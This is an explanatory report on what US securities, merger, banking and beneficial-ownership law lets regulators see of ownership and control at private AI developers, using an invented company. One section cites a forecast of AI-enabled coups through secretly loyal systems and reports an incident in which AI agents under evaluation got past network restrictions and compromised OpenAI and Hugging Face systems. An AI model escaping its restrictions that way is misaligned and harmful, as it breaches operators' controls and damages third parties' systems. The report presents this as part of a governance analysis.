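# What regulators can see of ownership and control at private AI developers

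## Ownership, control and the records that show them

A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Several developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems grew large as private companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is private. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, spent years as private companies before filings for stock market listings made some of their records public.

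Control of a private company can change when employees or investors sell their shares, or when the company grants new rights to a partner or amends its charter, the founding document that sets out its classes of shares. Often no one has to inform a regulator of these steps. An internal shift is a change in who controls a company among people already inside it or tied to it, without a takeover by an outsider. For example, one founder may buy out another, or a long-standing investor may gain a veto.

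### What a cap table records

The basic record of ownership is the capitalisation table, or cap table, in which a company lists who holds its shares, options and convertible securities, and in what amounts. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff glossary (2024), it also includes details such as the class of each security, the purchase price and the date of purchase or disposal. A cap table usually shows holdings on a single date. Some entries are securities that may later become shares. A convertible note is a loan that typically turns into shares at the next funding round, and an option is a right to buy shares later at an agreed price. Readers of the same table can therefore calculate different ownership percentages, depending on whether they count these securities.

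The larger gaps concern control. A shareholder can sign a proxy, which authorises someone else to cast their votes, and still be listed in the table of shareholders. Several shareholders can make a voting agreement, a contract to vote the same way, and still appear unconnected. Rights to appoint directors and veto decisions are set out in the charter or separate contracts, not in the table. The listed holder may also be a nominee, a person or firm that holds shares for someone whose name does not appear.

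### Four kinds of control

Control of a company has at least four parts, and a person can hold one without the others. An economic stake is a claim on the company's value and may carry no vote. Voting power is the share of votes a person can cast or direct, whether or not they own the shares. The right to appoint directors matters separately because the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. Contractual influence is what a person can require or block under an agreement with the company.

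Marram Labs is an invented developer with five directors and 1,000 shares that carry a claim on its value. A different person holds the most of each kind of control.

| Person | Holding | Share of value | Share of votes | Directors chosen | Veto by contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, an investor | 450 non-voting shares | 45% | 0% | 0 | None |
| Ben, the founder | 150 shares with ten votes each | 15% | 79% | 2 | None |
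| Chidi, an outside trustee | One special share with no claim on value | 0% | 0% | 3 | None |
| Dana, who owns the data centres | No shares | 0% | 0% | 0 | Sale of the company; new share issues |
| The staff, together | 400 shares with one vote each | 40% | 21% | 0 | None |

Ben casts 1,500 of the 1,900 votes and wins every ordinary shareholder vote, but Chidi's three directors can dismiss him as chief executive. If a buyer appears, Ana stands to receive the most money but has no say in the sale, and Dana can block it even if everyone else wants it. The cap table lists Ana, Ben, Chidi and the staff, but not Dana. A reader without the charter would also assume that Chidi's single share hardly matters.

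If Ben signs an irrevocable proxy that lets Dana vote his shares, she controls 79 per cent of the votes in addition to holding her vetoes. The cap table stays the same because no shares have changed hands.

Real companies divide these powers too. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, under the share structure in Anthropic's listing filing, the founders' jointly owned company has one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes and no economic rights. Under the same structure, a trust elects most of the board, and partners such as Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock. More commonly, investors in private companies buy preferred stock, which can carry the right to elect designated directors or approve major transactions.

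A contract can give one person extensive control over a company's decisions. Just before its stock market listing, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement that required its founder and chief executive's consent for 18 categories of action, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). Nearly nine years later, a shareholder challenged the agreement. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the shareholder in 2024, observing that companies now regularly use agreements with extensive veto rights to arrange their governance. Delaware's legislature responded that year by expressly permitting contracts that give stockholders approval rights over company action, provided the charter could lawfully contain the same terms, according to Law360's *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into Dexit Debate*. The state's Supreme Court later reversed the ruling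 because the challenge came too late. The shareholder was able to bring a case after learning of the agreement, but at a private company, only the signatories may have a copy of a similar document.

### Holders, and the people behind them

A beneficial owner is the individual who ultimately owns or controls a holding, regardless of whose name is on the record. Each statute sets its own test. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 US law against anonymous companies, the term covers any individual who exercises substantial control over an entity or owns or controls at least 25 per cent of its ownership interests, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor. Ana passes that test with her 45 per cent. Ben, with 15 per cent of the value, would pass through substantial control, and Dana would pass only if her two vetoes amounted to such control.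 US banking law starts from a threshold of 25 per cent of a class of voting securities, so Ana's non-voting shares do not count towards it.

Four kinds of transaction or contract recur at AI developers:

- A secondary sale is a sale of existing shares by a holder to a buyer, as opposed to new shares issued by the company. The company receives no money from it.
- A tender offer is an organised offer to buy shares from many holders at one price. Either the company or a third party can make one, as the SEC's investor guide *Tender Offer* notes, and at AI developers the sellers are usually employees.
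- A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company or fund set up to hold one investment for several investors, who appear on the cap table as a single holder.
- A side letter is a private contract giving one investor or partner rights that are not in the company's charter.

SPVs can be stacked. Cooley's *SEC Eyes Pre-IPO Share Sales as Private Market Retail Access Expands* (2026) describes vehicles that buy from the company, from its shareholders, or through other vehicles that already hold the stock. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, warns in *Know the Risks of Pre-IPO Funds and Potential Fraud* (2026) that a buyer may end up several layers away from the actual shares. Many private companies require their own approval for any transfer of shares, and a transfer without it may be void. The company can therefore see its direct holders, but it may not see an investor who sells an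 interest in the SPV, because the SPV remains the holder. A look-through rule requires reporting of the people behind an intermediate holder as well as the holder itself.

### Change-in-control review

In some industries, a regulator assesses anyone who is about to take control of a sensitive firm, and can usually refuse them. This is called change-in-control review, and banks are the standard example. The international benchmark is *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), set by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors. It calls for clear definitions of significant ownership and controlling interest, and for supervisors to approve changes in either ownership or control, or be notified of them immediately. Supervisors should also be able to reverse or otherwise deal with unreported changes.

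The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) reviews changes in control of US national banks, and its *Change in Bank Control* (2023) sets out the procedure. Anyone seeking the power to vote 25 per cent or more of a class of voting securities, or to direct the bank's management or policies, must notify the OCC at least 60 days before acquiring it. The OCC then investigates the person's competence, experience, integrity and finances. It can disapprove the acquisition, but if it does not act within the review period, the acquirer may go ahead.

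The OCC evidently regards control as more than a count of shares. It presumes that a holding of 10 per cent or more gives control in certain cases, for example where no other shareholder would have more votes. The acquirer can rebut the presumption by committing in writing to stay off the board, place no more than one representative on it, limit contact with management, and let management vote the shares at or above the 10 per cent mark in proportion to everybody else's votes.

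Bank rules also apply to people who cross a threshold without buying anything. A shareholder with 220 of a bank's 1,000 voting shares has 22 per cent. If the bank buys back and cancels 150 of the other shareholders' shares, that holding rises to 25.9 per cent of the remaining 850. The Federal Reserve's rule (eCFR, *Transactions requiring prior notice*) counts such an increase as an acquisition. The OCC allows the shareholder to file notice within 90 days after the event. The OCC's manual gives a second example, in which the largest shareholder sells a 30 per cent interest to several unconnected buyers. An unrelated shareholder with 22 per cent is then the largest, and must file a notice or rebut the presumption of control.

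The weakness is that someone has to report the change. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, two shareholders who privately agree on how to vote are acting in concert, even if the agreement is unwritten, but the regulator has no automatic way of learning about it. The people required to file may not realise that they have to. Bank Director's *Are Your Owners Violating the Change in Bank Control Act?* attributes inadvertent violations to the presumption that certain groups act in concert. Owners have a reason to check, because the OCC can fine late filers and force them to sell. The Basel standard adds a source besides the acquirer, since supervisors are to obtain the names of significant shareholders, including the people behind nominees, from the bank itself through periodic reports or on-site examination.

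### Why control of an AI developer might concern the public

The most alarming argument is that the leaders of an AI project could use it to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that they could build systems secretly loyal to them, or reserve the best capabilities for themselves in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence. A very small group might then stage a coup even in an established democracy. This is a forecast, not a record of any owner's conduct, and it assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in those fields. Some versions of the scenario also require armies or governments to adopt the systems.

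Control of a company can also affect its ordinary decisions about safety. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control, the ability to monitor or stop an AI system, from institutional control, which exists when identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. The paper cites an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The paper is about decision-makers rather than shareholders, but whoever picks the directors can change the decision-makers, so a transfer of votes or appointment rights can affect safety.

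*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that the principles governing AI behaviour rest on corporate judgment because no democratic body has authority to determine them. If so, the public has some interest in knowing whose judgment it is.

The opposing view is that a private company's ownership is a private matter until someone shows harm. Holding shares is lawful, and laws against fraud and other crimes apply whoever the owners are. Disclosure also takes staff time, may reveal prices and bargaining positions to rivals, and exposes individuals who have done nothing wrong. The US Treasury cited the burden on legitimate business in March 2025 when it exempted domestic companies from reporting their beneficial owners. GAO recommended that the Treasury look for ways to address the resulting gaps in information, and the Treasury disagreed. That dispute was about shell companies and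 illicit finance, however, so it settles little about AI developers.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. If misuse of control can be seen early and courts can undo it, waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable and a standing duty to report adds little. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions is meaningful only if someone can intervene beforehand. Under bank law, the OCC already normally examines an acquirer before any depositor has lost money. It is debatable whether AI developers are enough like banks to justify the same treatment. Confidential reporting to a regulator would answer part of the privacy objection, but not the objection to cost.

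### Four levels of visibility

A fact about ownership or control can be visible to one party and hidden from another, and there are four levels to keep apart.

The company knows what is in its cap table, its charter and the contracts it has signed. Marram Labs knows about Dana's vetoes because it granted them. It may not know who has invested through an SPV, or that two of its shareholders have agreed to vote together.

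A regulator's legal powers determine what it can demand. The Basel Committee expects bank supervisors to have full access to a bank's board, management, staff and records. That kind of power lets a regulator obtain documents that a company would never publish, though the regulator has to know enough to ask for them. Regulators without it may have to rely on the company's cooperation.

Others must report to a regulator unasked only when a trigger applies, meaning an event or threshold that creates a duty to report or seek approval. One example of such a report is the 60-day bank notice. Another is Form D, a brief notice that a company files with the SEC after certain private sales of its securities. Form D names the company's executive officers and gives the size of the offering, but it does not list shareholders.

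The public usually sees the least. GAO found that most US states collect the names of a corporation's officers or directors, but most do not collect information on its shareholders. Journalists, court cases and stock market filings sometimes add to this. Ben's proxy to Dana would appear at none of the four levels unless Ben or Dana disclosed it, or a regulator with the power to question them thought to ask.

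## What US securities and merger law asks of a company that has not listed

An unlisted company in the United States may have to make several filings related to its ownership. Securities law, which exists mainly to protect investors, requires most of them, and merger law, which exists to protect competition, requires one. Congress designed one report to reveal a possible change of control. Anyone whose holding passes 5 per cent of a class of voting shares must file it, but the requirement does not apply to most companies that have stayed private.

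### Registration by number of holders

A company can become subject to public reporting without listing its shares. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a company to register a class of shares with the SEC if, on the last day of its fiscal year, it has more than $10 million in total assets and the class has either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are institutions and individuals who meet certain standards, mostly of income or wealth. Any leading AI developer has more than $10 million in assets, so whether it must register depends on the number and type of its holders.

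Registration makes public a statutory list of information, including the rights attached to each class of shares, the holders of more than 10 per cent of a class, the charter, material contracts and any voting trust agreements. If Marram Labs had to register, its filing would describe Ben's ten-vote shares and Chidi's right to choose three directors. It would probably also include the contract that gives Dana her vetoes.

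Large private companies can stay below the limits because of the way they count. eCFR's *Definition of securities “held of record”* gives the counting rule as of August 2026. An organisation that appears in the company's records as the owner of shares counts as one person, however many people have invested in it. An SPV with hundreds of investors is therefore one holder. People who received their shares as employee pay, in transactions exempt from registration, do not count at all. The figures for an invented company show the effect:

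| Who has invested | People | Holders of record under Section 12(g) |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited investors who hold shares directly | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Current and former staff with shares issued as pay | 3,000 | 0 |
| Investors in 12 SPVs | 3,000 | 12 |
| Total | 7,100 | 1,112 |

The exclusion for staff applies only to the person who earned the shares, so outsiders who buy those shares do count. If all 3,000 employees sold to a single fund, though, the total would rise by only one. Companies also count each class separately, so 1,500 holders of preferred stock and 1,500 holders of common stock do not add up to 3,000.

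The rule requires a company to look behind the record holder in some cases. If the company knows that shares are in a voting trust, it must count the people who hold interests in the trust. A custodian that holds shares for many separate accounts counts once for each account, according to SEC staff guidance in PwC's *How is the number of record holders determined under Rule 12g5-1?* Under the broadest provision, the company must count the people behind a holding individually if it knows, or has reason to know, that the form of holding serves primarily to circumvent registration. That primary purpose is hard to prove because SPVs have ordinary uses. Panellists at an SEC event recommended them for simplifying a cap table when many small investors buy in, according to the SEC's *45th Annual Report on the Forum* (2026).

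Timing weakens the test further. A company with a calendar fiscal year that gained its 2,000th holder on 2 January 2026 would have until 30 April 2027 to register. PocketLaw's *Registration of securities; exemption from section 12(g)* shows that investors' accredited status is determined at the end of the year rather than at purchase, so the company would also have to check whether its investors still qualified.

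Congress set the present limits in 2012, when it also excluded shares issued as pay from the count. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Registration requirements for securities* lists no change to the section after 2015. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, suggested in 2021 that the agency reconsider how companies count holders, since record holders bear little relation to actual investors. Policy has since moved towards wider access to private markets. At the time of the forum in March 2026, Congress was considering the INVEST Act, which would change the definition of an accredited investor, and SEC staff had instructions to discuss an accreditation exam with FINRA. Lynn's *Back to School Edition* (2026) lists SEC proposals expected by October on exempt offerings and on resales of restricted shares. Law360's *SEC Proposes Expanding Private Market Access* reports further proposals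 for funds and their advisers. A broader definition of "accredited" would loosen Section 12(g) without amending it, because fewer holders would count towards the limit of 500.

This test is a poor guide to control because it measures how widely a company has spread its shares. A developer owned entirely by three people will never have to register under Section 12(g), and when one large holder buys out small shareholders, the company moves further from the limit.

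### Form D and new share issues

A company that sells new shares privately under the SEC's Regulation D must file Form D within 15 days of the first sale, and anyone can read it in the SEC's online database. The company must name its executive officers, its directors and anyone who acted as a promoter in the past five years, meaning a person who took the initiative in founding or organising it. It must also state the exemption it relies on, the amount it has sold and the number of investors so far.

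A new director's name on a Form D can suggest that an investor has gained a board seat. But the company does not name its investors on the form, or attach its charter or any side letter. A secondary sale does not lead to a Form D because the company is not issuing anything, so half of a developer's voting shares could pass from one investor to another without one. A company can also avoid the form by relying directly on the Securities Act's exemption for private offerings instead of using Regulation D.

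SEC staff recently published answers to common questions about Form D. Uyeda (2026), an SEC commissioner, described them as a consolidation of existing guidance, so Form D is still not an ownership report.

### Five per cent reports and tender offers

Sections 13(d) and 13(g) of the Exchange Act come closest to a general duty to report control. Anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5 per cent of a registered class of voting shares must file a public report. A beneficial owner is anyone with the power to vote or sell the shares, or to direct someone else to do so. People who agree to act together count as one owner. The longer report, Schedule 13D, covers the owner's plans for the company and any contracts concerning its shares. Certain institutions and passive investors may file the shorter Schedule 13G. The SEC (2023) revised the deadlines for both, and an initial Schedule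 13D is now due within five business days.

If Marram's voting shares were registered, Dana would have to report her irrevocable proxy from Ben, because it gives her the power to vote his shares, even though she owns none herself. Ana would not have to report her 45 per cent economic stake, because her shares have no vote. This is a sensible way to identify control, but it applies only to registered classes, and a company that has not listed and has stayed below the Section 12(g) limits usually has none. Such a company may register voluntarily at any time, as Securities Law Blog's *Section 12(g) Registration* (2021) notes, but it would then take on the other burdens of public reporting.

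Regulation 14E sets rules of conduct for any tender offer, including one for a private company's shares. The offer must normally stay open for at least 20 business days, subject to exemptions, and for at least another ten business days after a change in price. The buyer must pay promptly once the offer closes. If someone other than the company makes the offer, the company must tell its shareholders within ten business days whether it recommends the offer, opposes it or takes no position. The law also prohibits fraud and restricts trading on inside information about the offer.

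A tender offer requires no filing with the SEC when the shares are unregistered and the company does not otherwise report to the agency. Schedule TO, which buyers must file publicly for many tender offers, falls under separate rules for registered shares and reporting companies. In a private company's offer, such as OpenAI's employee share sales, the sellers receive the terms and the company learns who the direct buyers are. The SEC may see the papers only if it investigates. Even then, the papers may not explain how the sale will change the balance of votes, because the rules meant to give sellers enough time and equal treatment do not require the buyer to do so.

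### Premerger notification

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 has the widest reach over private companies. It applies to purchases of voting shares, registered or not, from either the company or an existing shareholder. The buyer and the company must both notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and the buyer must then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the purchase. The agencies use this time to decide whether the deal would harm competition. They keep the filings confidential.

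The main threshold for reporting a deal under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act is $133.9 million for deals that close on or after 17 February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026). It applies to the buyer's total holding in the company after the deal, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026), so an investor with $130 million of voting shares would cross it by buying another $5 million. Holdings between $133.9 million and $535.5 million are reportable only if the parties also meet a size test, according to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*.

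At a developer worth $300 billion, $133.9 million buys less than 0.05 per cent of the company. The Act can therefore apply to very small stakes, although many are exempt because the investor holds no more than 10 per cent of the votes and does not intend to influence the business. An investor who buys more may have to file again on passing higher thresholds, the last of which is 50 per cent of the voting securities.

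The Act does not cover non-voting shares. A voting security lets its holder vote for directors, either now or after conversion into another security. Ana could buy her 450 non-voting shares at any price without notifying anyone. If they were convertible into voting shares, they would count as voting securities, but the purchase would be exempt, and she would have to notify the agencies only before converting them.

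Proxies are the more serious omission. The Act applies when someone acquires voting securities, and under the FTC's rules the holder of a security is its beneficial owner. Section 13(d) uses the same term but a different test. Under the FTC's test, the right to vote is one sign of ownership, alongside the right to any gain, the risk of loss and the power to sell. A proxy transfers only the vote, so on its own it does not ordinarily require a filing. Dana could gain 79 per cent of Marram's shareholder votes through Ben's proxy without having to notify the FTC or the Department of Justice. Her vetoes would not require notice either, since a contract right to block a decision is not a voting security. A shareholder whose percentage rises because the company has bought back other people's shares has acquired nothing, so no notice is due, unlike at a bank.

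The Act also exempts purchases by a holder who already has at least 50 per cent of the voting securities. This makes sense for competition purposes, because the holder normally controls the company already. But if a charter requires a two-thirds vote to remove a safety committee, a founder who goes from 55 to 70 per cent gains the power to remove it alone, and does not have to notify the agencies of the purchase.

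At companies with special shares, the 50 per cent figure can differ from the share of votes. The FTC's formula takes a holder's portion of the votes within a class and multiplies it by the portion of the board that the class elects. At Marram, Ben and the staff vote together for two of the five directors, so Ben's figure is

(1,500 ÷ 1,900) × (2 ÷ 5) ≈ 32 per cent.

Chidi's figure is 60 per cent because Chidi's one special share elects three of the five directors. Ben's figure is below half, so Ben could not use the exemption to buy out the staff. Without that special share, if the ordinary shares elected the whole board, Ben's figure would be 79 per cent and the purchase would be exempt.

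The same example shows a weakness of a dollar threshold. If Chidi sold the special share to Dana for $100 million, Dana would gain the right to choose a majority of the board. The Act normally values unlisted shares at their purchase price, and Dana holds no others, so the sale would fall below the $133.9 million threshold and need no notice.

The FTC introduced a longer HSR filing form in February 2025, which requires some buyers to disclose more about the people behind them, including certain limited partners in a fund who have rights over the choice of directors. A federal court in Texas set the new form aside on 12 February 2026, holding that the agency had exceeded its authority and acted arbitrarily (Nelson, *HSR in Flux*, 2026). The FTC asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to suspend the ruling during its appeal. Skadden's *Federal District Court in Texas Tosses FTC’s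 2025 HSR Filing Rules* (2026) reports that the court granted a temporary suspension until further order, which left the longer form in use late that month. The case affects how much the agencies learn about an SPV or fund that files, but not which transactions need a filing, so proxies, non-voting shares and vetoes are outside the Act under either version.

### Draft registration statements

A company that decides to list must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The statement includes a table of the shares beneficially owned by directors, executive officers and every holder of more than 5 per cent of a class of voting securities. The company must also describe its share classes and attach its charter and material contracts. Press reports of the Anthropic founders' 50.1 per cent vote, for example, came from the company's registration statement.

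SEC staff can see this material before the public does, because a company may submit a draft confidentially and revise it after receiving comments. The 2012 JOBS Act, which also raised the holder limits, introduced confidential submission, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories*. The act offered it to emerging growth companies, which have revenue below a set limit. SEC staff opened a similar process to other companies in 2017 and widened it in March 2025 to include companies registering under Section 12(g).

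A company preparing a first listing must publish its registration statement and earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, the meetings at which it presents the offering to investors. Until then, SEC staff may know who the main owners are, but shareholders' staff, customers and other agencies do not. If the company abandons the listing before that point, the ownership table may never become public. Companies also often leave the ownership percentages blank in early drafts until they are closer to setting a price.

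SEC staff read the draft to judge whether investors will receive proper disclosure. Unlike the OCC with banks, they do not assess whether the owners are fit to control the company, and they cannot refuse a listing because one founder has too many votes. The rule behind the ownership table may change, because the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a November 2026 proposal mainly about executive pay, lists it among the rules the agency plans to amend.

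### The case for leaving private companies alone

Supporters of the private-company exemption point first to the cost of being a reporting company, which needs audited accounts, regular filings and lawyers to prepare them. Panellists at the SEC's forum named regulatory and operating costs among the reasons fewer companies list, along with plentiful private capital, volatile markets, pressure for predictable results and better ways to sell private shares. Critics reply that light regulation of private markets is itself a reason to stay private. The SEC has concentrated on making public markets more attractive. Its May 2026 proposals would let more companies use a short registration form. *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* (Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg, 2026) describes them as potentially the largest offering reform in over 20 years.

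Confidentiality is a separate concern, because a contract for computing power may be among the documents an AI developer least wants rivals to read.

The third argument is that investors in private companies can look after themselves. A venture fund can demand accounts, a board seat or a veto before it invests. Section 12(g) partly reflects this reasoning, since it allows a company four times as many holders when nearly all of them are accredited.

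The argument from sophisticated investors is the weakest of the three at answering worries about control. It explains why a fund may not need the SEC's help, but people affected by an AI developer's decisions have usually not negotiated any terms with it. Investors do provide some protection, since one with a veto over new share classes will learn if a founder tries to create shares with extra votes, and may stop it. But that investor may be the one gaining control, or may accept the change because it makes the company more valuable.

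Cost is a good reason not to require full registration, but a weaker reason not to require a short notice that voting power has changed, since the notice would need no audited accounts. Tracing the people behind several layers of funds would still take work. Companies already give the FTC sensitive deal documents in private, so concerns about confidentiality need not rule out such a notice. However, the notice is useful only if the agency that receives it can act on it, and neither the SEC nor the FTC has a general power to stop a shift in control that harms neither investors nor competition.

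Supporters can also object that lowering securities law's limits to reach a few AI developers would burden the thousands of ordinary companies the law covers. This is a strong reason to keep the current limit on the number of holders, but a much weaker reason to oppose a separate duty that applies only to those developers.

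## The Corporate Transparency Act, from 2021 to the 2026 final rule

For a short time, the Corporate Transparency Act required tens of millions of companies to tell the government who controls them, which securities law and merger law do not require of most private companies. Congress passed the Act in 2021 to help investigators find the people behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide the proceeds of crime. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, wrote the rules and runs the register.

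Large AI developers never had to report under the Act, because it exempts companies with enough staff and sales. The holding companies and special-purpose vehicles through which founders and investors own shares in these developers often did have to report, until the Treasury exempted them in March 2025.

### What a company had to report

The Act, reproduced in govinfo's *Beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*, defines a reporting company as a corporation, limited liability company (LLC) or similar entity created by filing a document with a state's secretary of state or a similar office. A foreign company also counts if it has registered to do business in a state through such a filing. The Act lists 23 exemptions and allows the Treasury to add more.

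Each reporting company had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over the company or owned or controlled at least 25 per cent of its ownership interests. Control could come through "any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship, or otherwise", so a person with no shares could qualify.

FinCEN's 2022 rule explained both tests. Under eCFR's *Reports of beneficial ownership information* (2024), which gives the regulation as it stood before the Treasury narrowed it, a person had substantial control if he or she:

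- was a senior officer, such as the chief executive, finance chief or general counsel;
- could appoint or remove a senior officer or a majority of the board;
- had substantial influence over important decisions, such as a merger, a new share issue or a major contract; or
- had any other form of substantial control.

To apply the 25 per cent test, a corporation calculated each person's share of the votes and of the value, and used the larger figure. It treated the person's options as exercised.

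Under these details, the beneficial owners of Marram Labs include Chidi and probably Dana, as well as Ana and Ben. Chidi chooses a majority of the board. Dana can veto a sale of the company and new share issues, which are both on the rule's list of important decisions. Ben meets the 25 per cent test too, because the rule uses his share of the votes instead of his smaller share of the value.

For each beneficial owner, the company reported a name, date of birth, address and the number of an identity document such as a passport. It did not have to state how much the person owned or which test the person had met, so Ben and a finance chief with no shares would have appeared in the same way.

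The Act required companies to look through intermediate holders unless the holder was itself exempt from the Act. A nominee did not count as a beneficial owner, so the company had to name the person for whom the nominee acted. For an exempt holder, the company named only the holder, not the people behind it.

Companies also had to keep their reports current. The statute allowed up to a year to report a change but required the Treasury to consider a shorter period, and FinCEN chose 30 days. A company that stopped qualifying for an exemption had 30 days to file its first report.

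### Who could consult the register

The register was confidential. Federal agencies could request information for national security, intelligence or law enforcement work, while state and local police needed a court's authorisation. According to the law firm SKO, financial institutions and their regulators could obtain information with the company's consent. Banks wanted this information because they have to check who owns the companies that open accounts with them.

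Shareholders, journalists and the general public had no access. The Act also gave no role to any agency that might supervise AI. Such an agency would have had to show that its request served one of the permitted purposes, and a general interest in who controls AI developers would probably not have qualified.

### The exemptions that matter for AI developers

FinCEN officials told GAO that Congress exempted some companies because the government could find their owners from other sources, and others because they seemed less likely to launder money. Banks are in the first group and large operating companies are in the second, so the exemption for large operating companies does not depend on another regulator knowing who owns them.

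Four of the exemptions are relevant to AI developers and their investors:

- **SEC-reporting issuer.** This covers a company that has registered a class of securities under Section 12 of the Exchange Act, or that has to file periodic reports after a registered offering. A newly listed company would qualify.
- **Large operating company.** The company must have more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, a physical office there, and more than $5 million in gross receipts or sales on the previous year's federal tax return. The 2022 rule excluded sales from outside the country.
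- **Subsidiary.** This covers a company owned or controlled by certain exempt entities. Under FinCEN's reading in 2022, exempt parents had to control or wholly own the subsidiary, so that an outsider could not take a partial stake in one and escape reporting.
- **Pooled investment vehicle.** This covers a fund run by a bank, a broker, an investment adviser registered with the SEC, or one of certain other regulated firms. Advisers to venture capital funds count even if they are not registered, provided that they have filed certain ownership details with the SEC. A private fund must also appear by name in its adviser's Form ADV, the form that advisers file with the SEC.

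A company must meet every condition to qualify as a large operating company, and none of the conditions concerns how much money it has raised. A laboratory with $1 billion from investors may have no sales. Interest on that money does not help it qualify, because the rule used the gross receipts or sales figure on the tax return, and corporations report interest separately.

### Four companies under the Act

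The table applies the rules to four invented US companies.

| Company | Main facts | Under the 2022 rule | Since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 2,000 US staff, a US office, $3 billion in US sales | Exempt as a large operating company | Exempt |
| Research laboratory | 60 US staff, $1 billion raised, $200,000 in sales | Reporting company | Released |
| Founders' holding LLC | No staff; holds the founders' shares in the AI developer | Reporting company | Released |
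| SPV | 80 investors; run by an unregistered adviser that does not qualify as a venture capital adviser | Reporting company | Released |

The AI developer was exempt from the start, and listing its shares would only have given it a second exemption. The Treasury's later changes did not change the developer's own duties.

The laboratory had enough staff to be exempt but not enough sales, so it would have had to name its senior officers, anyone who could choose most of its directors, and any individual with at least 25 per cent of its votes or value. If its sales had then passed $5 million, it could have stopped updating the register once its tax return showed them, just as its products were reaching more customers.

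The founders' LLC, the kind of company that Anthropic's founders use to hold their votes jointly, did not qualify for any exemption. The Act exempts subsidiaries of exempt companies, but the LLC is one of the developer's owners. The Act also exempts inactive companies, but only if they hold no assets, and the LLC holds shares.

Even so, the LLC's report might have left out some of the founders. Seven founders with equal interests would each hold about 14.3 per cent, below the 25 per cent threshold. The LLC would have to name whoever manages it, along with any other founder who has substantial influence over its important decisions. Whether an equal vote among seven people amounts to substantial influence is debatable.

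An SPV's report could be shorter still, and might name only the manager if the largest of the 80 investors has a 12 per cent interest and no say in how the SPV votes its shares. The manager's name would still help in tracing control, since the manager usually decides how to vote, but it would not show who had supplied the money. The same SPV could have been exempt from the beginning if a venture capital adviser with the right SEC filings ran it.

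### How the Treasury narrowed the Act

The reporting rule took effect on 1 January 2024, and existing companies had about a year to file. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, counted 32 million companies facing the year-end deadline. In December, weeks before the deadline, a federal court in Texas suspended enforcement nationwide.

The Supreme Court lifted that suspension in January 2025, as Butler Eagle's *Supreme Court allows small business registration rule to take effect* reports. The Justice Department had asked it to in the last days of the Biden administration. A second Texas order, in a separate case, still blocked enforcement until the judge lifted it in February, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025).

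The Treasury announced a change of policy on 2 March, and on 21 March FinCEN issued an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before considering public comments. The rule exempted every company created in the United States and redefined a reporting company as a foreign company registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction.

Under FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), foreign companies that must still report do not have to name their US beneficial owners, and those owners do not have to give the companies their details. A foreign company with only American owners may therefore have no owner to report.

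FinCEN counted 32,556,929 reporting companies in 2022. The interim rule left about 20,000 companies required to report, or 0.06 per cent of the earlier total, with roughly 5,000 new ones expected in each of the first three years. Existing and new companies together would file an average of just under 12,000 first reports a year over that period.

Because of the suspensions, the register may never have held reports from some companies that the law covered for more than a year. A laboratory, holding company or SPV formed before 2024 could have put off filing until the deadline, held off again when the Texas court intervened, and then become exempt.

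### Treasury's argument and GAO's reply

The Treasury based the exemption for US companies on its power to add to the Act's list of exempt companies. To use that power, it must find that collecting reports from a class of companies would not serve the public interest and would not greatly help police, intelligence or security agencies. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing.

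The Treasury's main argument was the burden on companies. Most of them were small and legitimate, and each had to identify its beneficial owners, collect their details and report any changes. The Treasury decided that the information was not useful enough to justify this work. In its reply to GAO, FinCEN also said that it was prioritizing national security and higher-risk areas, and that banks' checks on their customers reduced the remaining risk.

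In its report of 29 May 2026, GAO agreed that unnecessary burden should be reduced but disputed much of the rest of the justification for the interim rule. It found no analysis in the accompanying text to support the claim that ownership reports would not be highly useful. The Treasury's own 2024 risk assessment had described the lack of timely ownership information as the most significant gap in US defences against money laundering. GAO also cited a money launderer who used Wyoming shell companies to disguise about $16.5 million in drug proceeds.

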